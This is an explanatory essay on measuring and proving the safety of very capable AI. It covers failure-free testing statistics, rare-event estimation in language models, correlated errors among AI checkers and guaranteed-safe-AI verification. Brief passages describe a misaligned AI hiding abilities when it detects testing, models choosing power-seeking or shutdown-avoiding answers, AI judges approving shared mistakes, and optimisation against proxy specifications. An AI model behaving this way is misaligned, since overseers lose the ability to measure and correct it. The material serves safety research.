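A designer can run the system many times and count the failures instead of estimating the chance of a mistake by reasoning. This works well for common failures. If a pump jams 40 times in 1,000 starts, it fails about 4 percent of the time, and more starts will make that estimate more precise. But a superintelligence's worst failures may be ones that nobody has seen, and a tester with no failures to count can only put an upper limit on how often they happen.

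### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The tester wants n to be large enough that a system this bad would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Three hundred trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than 1 time in 100. The same confidence that it fails less than one time in a billion requires 3 billion trials without a failure.

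Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that this kind of confidence typically means a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that a system with a clean record has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 systems, of which 99 fail 1 time in 100 and one never fails. About five of the 99 will pass 300 trials by luck, so a system that passes is still probably a bad one.

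The rule also makes it very hard to test a system enough for long-term use. Suppose a company plans to use a system N times and wants less than a 5 percent chance of any failure. The failure rate has to be below about 0.05/N, and showing that takes about 3/(0.05/N) = 60N tests without a failure, or sixty for every planned use. That may be reasonable for a machine that acts once, but not for one that works all day for years.

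Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Even odds on another billion hours would require watching it run for a billion hours without failing. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million-hour figure more or less from the outset.

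### Butler and Finelli's table

The usual requirement for a critical system on a civil airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The number of hours a fleet flies helps justify such a strict limit. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

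In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined what it would take to confirm a figure ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate fails on average once in 10 billion hours. They calculated how long testers would have to wait for a single failure with up to 10,000 copies running at once. The table adds to their results a row for a million copies and a column for the rule of three.

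| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure | Clean running needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

Butler and Finelli ruled out this kind of testing because they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer. Each copy of an AI costs only the computing power to run it, so testing a million copies would be expensive but possible. In principle, then, AI developers could measure levels of reliability that aircraft engineers in 1993 could not.

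The last row depends on three assumptions. The copies have to face different situations, because a million copies that get the same inputs and respond in the same way amount to one test. The situations also have to match real use, which is difficult when the uses that matter most are too dangerous to rehearse. And the tested system has to be the one that goes into service. If the developer updates the AI halfway through, the failure-free results from before the update apply to the old version.

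Many short runs can also miss what one long run would reveal. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A tiny rounding error in how its software measured time grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been on for about 100 hours. A million one-hour tests would all have passed. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to sample every stage separately, which takes even longer. An AI that keeps memories or modifies itself would probably change a good deal between its first hour and its ten-thousandth.

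However, the amount of testing needed depends on how many decisions a system makes, not how many hours it runs, so a system that rarely has to act can be much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a month needs only 16 days. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, which removes most of the gain. An AI that makes one large decision a month may well spend much of the month on it.

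For a superintelligence, the weakest assumption seems to be that somebody recognises each failure. Butler and Finelli note that even for ordinary software, checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. If an AI designs a drug with a side effect that appears after ten years, a shorter test will record a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a misaligned AI might deliberately hide an ability when it can tell it is being tested, and that testers look only for the dangers they have thought of.

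Barnett and Thiergart also give an example of how much a reassuring result can depend on the testers' skill. On a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can prove an AI has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The rule of three can't correct for this, because it only bounds the failure rate under the testers' conditions and by their definition of failure.

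### Why counting fixed bugs does not help

Testers normally find and fix bugs as they go, so their data come from a program that is improving rather than one that has run for years without failure. Statistical models called reliability growth models extrapolate from this improvement, and they give good predictions for ordinary software.

Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model, which predicts how a program's failure rate falls as bugs are fixed, to data from an earlier experiment. The first version of one program failed on 98 percent of its inputs. After testers fixed a handful of bugs, it failed on less than 0.1 percent, and on the fitted line each further fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. For a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours is roughly 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The line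 reaches that rate after 23 fixes.

Testers have to find bugs before they can fix them. When only the 23rd bug remains, it makes the program fail about once in 10¹⁴ inputs and would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug alone ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on a line fitted to a few common bugs holding for extremely rare ones.

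Littlewood and Strigini attribute the slowdown to testing finding the bugs that cause frequent failures early. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Evidence from some large systems suggests that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

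A fix can also introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to how bad it might be. The only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the program for a long time after the fix without a failure, so the rule of three applies again. This is a particular problem for AI developers, because retraining a model to remove one fault changes the whole model a little, and its record from before the retraining may no longer apply.

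### When more clean tests lower confidence

A long run of tests without a failure can itself become a reason for doubt, because of how cautious assessors combine test results with what they already believe.

Bayesian assessors normally need a starting probability for every possible failure rate, but few have evidence for such a detailed curve. They may be able to defend only one statement, such as 75 percent confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands. Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced in 2011, starts from that statement alone. It considers every curve consistent with the statement and uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests.

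Suppose this assessor needs the failure rate to be below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable curve puts a 75 percent chance on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 25 percent chance on a rate just above 1 in 10,000. Failure-free tests are much stronger evidence against the higher rate, so 10,000 of them raise confidence that the requirement is met from 75 to 88 percent, and 30,000 raise it to 98 percent.

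This caution requires much more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants a 99 percent chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If the assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. If the assessor commits to only two points on that prior distribution and assumes the worst everywhere else, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the points are.

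Those calculations still treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption, using a model in which each result can make the same result more likely on the next test. At the extreme, every test has the same result as the one before it. A system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each test then has a 99.99 percent chance of a clean record no matter how many tests the assessor runs, because only the first test provides any information. In practice, tests could be dependent because every test case is too easy, or because a faulty checker misses failures.

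Suppose the assessor from the example thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the tests are related in this way. The table gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs, with and without this suspicion.

| Clean tests so far | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5 percent suspicion that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
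| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | above 99.9% | 43% |
| 500,000 | above 99.9% | 9% |

As tests without failures accumulate, confidence rises, levels off at about 90 percent and then collapses. A system that fails 1 time in 100,000 should have failed about five times in 500,000 tests. If it has not failed once, either it has been very lucky or the tests can't reveal its failures, and the second explanation soon becomes much more likely. Salako and Zhao proved that confidence always eventually falls towards zero if the assessor starts with any suspicion that the tests can't reveal failures and a continuous probability distribution for the failure rate.

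The later paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes two ways out. One is that the assessor may have grounds for thinking the software has no faults, as might be true of a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. A fault-free system would produce a perfect record, so the record no longer looks suspicious. With a 70 percent chance that the system is fault-free and the same 5 percent suspicion, confidence levels off at about 93 percent. The paper rules this out for self-driving cars because their software is too complicated to be perfect, and a superintelligence would presumably be more complicated still.

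The other solution is to observe a few failures. An isolated failure among many successes proves that the tests can detect failures and do not all have the same outcome, so confidence can then grow towards certainty as more successes follow. Testers could get a similar benefit by planting known faults and checking that the tests catch them, but this would not show whether the tests can catch kinds of fault that nobody knows how to plant.

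These figures are worst cases, and an assessor could reasonably believe that the truth is better. But even a small suspicion that the worst case is true matters. A developer who runs a million copies of an AI for a year and sees no failures would need a good explanation of why there were none.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can learn more from each trial if they measure how close it came to failing. This is easier with language models than with most systems, because a model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then chooses one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a refusal hundreds of times and then a harmful answer.

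In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A request that looks safe when tested once may therefore have a small, measurable chance of producing a harmful answer, and testers can study how that chance varies between requests.

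Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that had not yet occurred. For each of a few hundred test requests, they measured the probability of a bad output, such as a key fact about how to make a dangerous substance. They then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of a bad output and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. In their formula, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests, here by a third. The worst of 10,000 requests should therefore have a chance of about 1 in 460, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15. The tester can make this forecast even if none of the first 1,000 requests has produced a bad output.

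The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fitted it to the ten highest probabilities in each test set and compared the forecasts with what happened on up to 90,000 requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of set-ups, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been very far off.

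They also forecast how often an AI would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under thousands of sets of instructions, and the predicted probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real tools.

The forecasts depended heavily on the choice of formula. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the same data. When they forecast how many requests would be likely to produce a bad output, their own method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 and the lognormal by a factor of 2,000 or more. Similarly, several curves fitted the ordinary loads on the cable in the first section but disagreed by a factor of hundreds at the breaking point. Jones and colleagues could tell which curve was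 better only because they had the 90,000 requests to check against.

The researchers expect the method to work for billions of requests, since that means extending the same line only a little further. They could not check this because producing that many requests would have cost too much. They also studied only the effect of scale, and their test requests came from the same source as the later ones. The forecasts therefore don't cover attackers who change their approach when one fails, or users who find new things to do with a model.

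Angell and colleagues tackled a different problem, the large number of samples needed to measure a small probability for a single request. Using importance sampling, they altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collected answers from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful answer half the time and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000. Each harmful answer from the altered model then counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. In 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful. Together they count as 0.05 of an answer, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The original model would most likely have produced no harmful answers in 500 tries.

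The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the ordinary estimates came from 10,000 samples per request, so the comparison cannot confirm estimates for failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. The method also needs an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original, and the researchers could build one only because they had examples of harmful answers to steer it towards. Innocent changes in wording could also shift the probability by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

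Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in much smaller models. They tried to estimate the chance that a model's output has some property when its inputs are drawn at random from a given source. If that chance is far below one divided by the number of samples, ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. They chose a trivial property, that the model's top choice for the next word is one particular word, so that they could measure the true chance by running small models on about 4 billion random inputs.

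Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used those measurements to compare methods on events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models with one, two and four layers. Large commercial models have many more layers. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If half of all cases reach the first step, half of those reach the second, and so on for 30 steps, about one case in a billion reaches the last, but the probability of each step is easy to measure. The tester has to keep creating new cases that have already reached a given step, and does this by making small changes to the model's internal state.

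Every method Parulekar and Liu tested had a characteristic fault. Searching for inputs that trigger the event often found none for the rarest words, giving an estimate of zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's internal states tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. The ladder came closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from word to word, and it sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. They traced some of these underestimates to the curve they had assumed for the internal states, which had the wrong shape in its tail. The method that overestimates may be better for setting a safety margin, since it did better than the ladder when they penalised underestimates heavily.

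A third approach estimates a network's outputs from its weights, without sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety theory, calculate how the typical values and spread of a network's internal signals change from layer to layer, and use this to estimate the likely outputs. For the same amount of computation, the method beat ordinary sampling, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. So far it works for small networks with random weights and simple random inputs. Nobody has shown that it works for large models whose weights have been structured by training.

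If it did, it would improve on the rule of three, because the calculation would not have to wait for a failure or even a near miss. It would still need a formal description of the inputs and of what counts as a failure. The sampling methods have another limitation, which more computing power can reduce but not remove. Researchers check them against events common enough to count by brute force, and even in 4 billion samples, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance turns up only about four times. For rarer events they have to trust the method, and the methods checked so far fail most often on the rarest events tested.

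### Independent programs and identical copies

Engineers routinely build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing several copies of each part and using the majority output. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write the same program. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run about 3 times in a trillion, and a system that runs once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Testers could confirm the one-in-a-million figure for each version with about 3 million runs without a failure.

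Without independence the calculation no longer holds, and the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by having students write 27 versions of a program from one specification and running all of them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs. At that rate, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted more than 1,200 such inputs.

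Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and every programmer has a 50 percent chance of getting it wrong but gets the rest right. Each program then fails on 1 input in 2,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 4 million inputs. In this example they fail together once in 4,000, even though neither programmer saw the other's work. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that separately written versions improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

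Testing cannot easily measure how often redundant versions of a program fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed the versions failed independently, they would think the system several hundred times safer than it is. Showing directly that joint failures are rarer than one in a billion hours would take as much testing as showing the same for a single program.

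AI models show the same pattern. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Chance alone would give about 33 percent on a question with three wrong options. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models whose mistakes resemble its own.

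These results come from exam questions and from models that have since been surpassed. Still, the trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to use one advanced AI to check another. Part of the cause may be that the models train on much the same text. Difficulty may also contribute, since questions that defeat a very good model are likely to defeat every model.

Copies of a single AI are the extreme case of checkers that make the same mistakes, but they can still catch some errors. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of its errors are slips that a second attempt would avoid. Suppose an AI gets 1 answer in 1,000 wrong, and that nine-tenths of those errors are slips and one-tenth are mistakes that every copy makes. One copy checking the work will catch nearly all of the slips, which reduces the error rate to about 1 in 10,000. A hundred more copies will hardly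 reduce it further. An AI company that measured only the improvement from the first copy could easily overestimate the improvement from the next hundred.

The same weakness affects the test with a million copies. No human staff could read what a million AIs produce in a year, so other AIs would have to decide which results count as failures. If the judges are copies of the system, or were trained in much the same way, they will tend to approve mistakes they would have made themselves. Those mistakes would never enter the record, however long the test ran, so a record with no failures would be very weak evidence of safety. This is the problem of the faulty checker in Salako and Zhao's account.

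A superintelligence could reduce the problem by building checkers that work differently from itself, and it might be much better at this than a software company with three teams of programmers. The checkers most likely to help are those that do not depend on its beliefs. For example, a strain gauge on a bridge measures how far the steel has stretched even if the designer's theory of steel is wrong, although the designer still has to decide where to put it.

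## Can mathematical proof replace observation?

A proof checker, like a strain gauge, does not depend on the beliefs of the AI whose work it checks. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to build one. A superintelligence could submit a proof with a billion steps, far too long for anyone to follow, and people could still confirm that it was valid. A proof can also cover situations nobody has observed, so some researchers see it as a way past the limits of testing.

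### A small proof and its assumptions

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must do. Suppose a program must take two whole numbers, low and high, and return a whole number from low to high, inclusive. It adds the two numbers, halves the sum and drops any fraction.

This works because the sum is at least twice low and at most twice high, so half of it lies between low and high. Dropping a fraction cannot raise the result, and it cannot take the result below low because low is a whole number. Testers could try a billion pairs of numbers and still not be certain about the next pair, but this proof covers every pair.

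However, the argument assumes that numbers have no upper limit. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, their sum does not fit. The computer wraps it round to a negative number, and the program returns about minus 397 million.

Programmers often search a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain the answer. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a program of this kind and proved it correct. In 2006 the engineer Joshua Bloch reported that Bentley's program could fail on very long lists, because adding two positions to find the middle could produce a number too large for the program to store. The version Bloch had written for the Java programming language contained the same bug, which nobody had noticed for about nine years.

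Adding half the difference between the numbers to low avoids the overflow, and a verification tool that modelled 32-bit numbers would have rejected the original program. But the improved proof still assumes that the chip adds correctly and that the specification describes what the user needs. This specification doesn't quite do that, because a program that always returned low would meet it. A search that relied on such a program could take a billion steps to go through a billion names, instead of about 30.

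Verification can also apply to some skills that a neural network has learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network and turned it into ordinary code. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

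### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend formal verification to AI systems that act in the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

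The AI can remain a black box. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, favours a gatekeeper that sits between the AI and any machinery it controls. The AI must supply a proof with each plan, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator learned from data, through causal models audited by experts, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. The scale for verifiers starts with ad hoc testing and has proof near the top.

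For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model could include other road users, the weather and the car's own components. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a simpler backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of rules.

The paper shows how to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps if the model is right. The probability that the AI meets the specification in reality is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps, but only about 37 percent over a million. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it, which brings back the problem of argument error.

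### What AI can prove by late 2026

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labour it required. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) reports that verifying a large protocol, a set of rules by which computers coordinate, can take several months even for people with strong intuitions about why it works.

AI is removing that obstacle. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (2026). The following month OpenAI's AI found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, that was faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed. The algorithm also came with a machine-checked proof, according to computer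 scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Computer-checked proofs could nearly eliminate mistakes in calculation, one of the three parts of argument error. Even an argument with a million steps is unlikely to contain a slip if a computer has checked every step. But errors in the theory or the model remain, as the Navier–Stokes proof illustrates. The theorem is certain as a statement about the equations, but real water never reaches infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, so they stop describing water at the scale of molecules.

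Progress of this kind has also changed the largest public effort to build guaranteed safe AI, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, then its director, had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled this because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the same abilities soon. The programme moved the planned £18 million to software tools for modelling and verification.

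The programme was also originally meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. In May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, having come to consider timely international agreement less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to place most of their trust in specifications and assumptions, and will need better ways to audit them.

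### Bugs that the proofs did not cover

The best evidence about those assumptions comes from software that has already been verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that each run on several coordinated computers. Code review and testing found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give.

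The bugs appeared when assumptions behind the verified parts didn't hold. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* place these bugs at the boundary between verified and unverified components. For example, a verified program still relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages and an unverified tool to check its proofs. Specifications can also be too weak. Suppose a bank's specification requires every reply to be correct but doesn't forbid carrying out the same request twice. If the network delivers a payment request twice, a program that meets this specification could pay twice.

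Proofs written by hand can also contain errors. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* cites EPaxos, a method for keeping computers in agreement, which its designers published with a formal specification and a manual proof of safety. Several years later, someone found a safety bug in the protocol. Machine checking is good at catching faulty proofs like this one, but it would not catch the double payment, because that proof has no errors.

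Hardware can break a guarantee in ways even further from the program's text. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit how modern processors save time. A processor often guesses the outcome of a decision in a program and works ahead, then discards the results if the guess was wrong. Suppose a program checks that a requested entry is among the 100 a user may read. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, then asks for entry 5,000, which holds a secret. The processor reads the secret before the check finishes and uses it to choose another item to fetch from memory. The check then fails and the processor discards its work, but the fetched item stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory. The attacker can work out the secret by timing which item loads quickly.

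A proof that the program never returns entry 5,000 is still true. Earlier proofs that software kept its secrets typically assumed that the processor carried out only the instructions the program called for and that discarded work left no trace. Since then, researchers have built models that include the processor's guessing and proved some programs safe within them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have also broken verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They cite work on memory chips, in which repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next.

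The facts behind Spectre were in the processors' blueprints for about two decades, so a superintelligence that verified the chip together with the program might well have found the attack. Spectre is therefore weaker evidence against proof than the graphite pile of 1890, where no document contained the missing fact. But it does show that a model can leave out a known mechanism for years because nobody thinks it matters to the property being proved.

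### Can the world model be good enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a widely used testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time directly on what could go wrong. He also thinks that modern AI models are far too large to verify, and that treating their stored numbers as exact real numbers to make verification easier would repeat the mistake in the midpoint proof and make any conclusion irrelevant.

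Omohundro agrees that verifying the largest networks directly is probably impractical, so he wants to check their outputs with a gatekeeper. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the concern about modeling the world by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. The model should allow for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that could not. Edward Teller's group did something similar when it assumed the worst about every number it did not know.

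Dalrymple and colleagues would also define a set of possible behaviours for people and require the specification to hold for all of them. Suppose a warehouse cart travels at 1 metre a second and can stop within half a second of detecting someone. If the model allows people to move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, a person covers at most 1.5 metres in that time and the cart at most half a metre. A cart that brakes whenever someone comes within 2 metres will therefore always stop before they meet, and the proof doesn't have to predict what the person will do. But a sprinter can reach 10 metres a second. To allow for sprinters, the cart would have to brake whenever someone came within 5.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it might never move.

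A wider set of behaviours makes the system safer but less useful. For an AI that talks to people, the set would have to include every way they might respond to its words, and it is hard to see what anyone could prove about such a set. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how to build a model of human psychology, or how to specify that an AI won't exploit that psychology. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that its supporters could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Others thought this unfair to a research programme less than a year old.

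Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed that machines that make DNA to order should work only under provable safety rules. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, which would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the machine would only have to prove that the sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. That is feasible, but the board still has to judge each sequence with ordinary science, and the machine could not make a new drug until the board had approved its sequence.

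Specifications raise a similar difficulty because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers every case. Designers may instead use a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal conditions but fail once an AI optimises for it. A more capable AI would search through more plans, and so would be more likely to find one that meets the specification but that its writers would have rejected.

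Their general defence is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, since other people can then look for omissions. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an AI could model the parts of the world that matter to its plan and miss the side effects. Its knowledge might also be spread through billions of numbers in a form that no verifier could use.

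Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect proof to be enough on its own, and also recommend monitors and backup systems. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitors but says they would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. A fair reply is that shipbuilders fit lifeboats even to ships they trust, though "guaranteed" is then a poor name for the result. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability for the rest. They want AI developers to do the same, and think the main obstacle to the guarantees is that current models are opaque.

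### Why a system cannot prove itself sound

A superintelligence that builds a successor might try to prove that the successor will be safe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. Since simulating a smarter successor amounts to building it, the AI needs a more abstract argument.

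In formal logic, the AI cannot establish that whatever its successor proves is true by arguing that the successor uses the same methods of proof as itself and that those methods are sound. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Call the system of proof S, and suppose S can prove its own soundness, meaning that for any statement P, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true". Kurt Gödel had shown how to build sentences that refer to themselves, so let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then P is true".

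1. Suppose S proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can also prove that it has proved L. Put together, the two give P, so S proves P.
2. S can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. By assumption, S also proves "if S proves P, then P is true". Joining this to the result of step 2 gives "if S proves L, then P is true".
4. That sentence is L, so S has proved L.
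5. By step 1, S therefore proves P.

These steps work for any P, so S could prove that 0 equals 1 or that any plan is safe, and its proofs would be worthless. A consistent system can therefore prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only for statements it can already prove.

Suppose an AI that uses S is considering a successor that will also use S and act only on plans it can prove safe. To approve this design, the AI needs to know that any plan S proves safe really is safe, including plans the AI has not thought of. S cannot prove that kind of general statement.

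One way round this is to give the successor a weaker system. If the AI uses S with an added axiom that S is sound, it can approve a successor that uses S alone. But that successor can approve only something weaker still. A hundred generations would need a hundred such axioms at the start, and the last generation would have none left. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. The paper also proposes getting round the obstacle with a formal system that has a separate notion of what an agent may assert.

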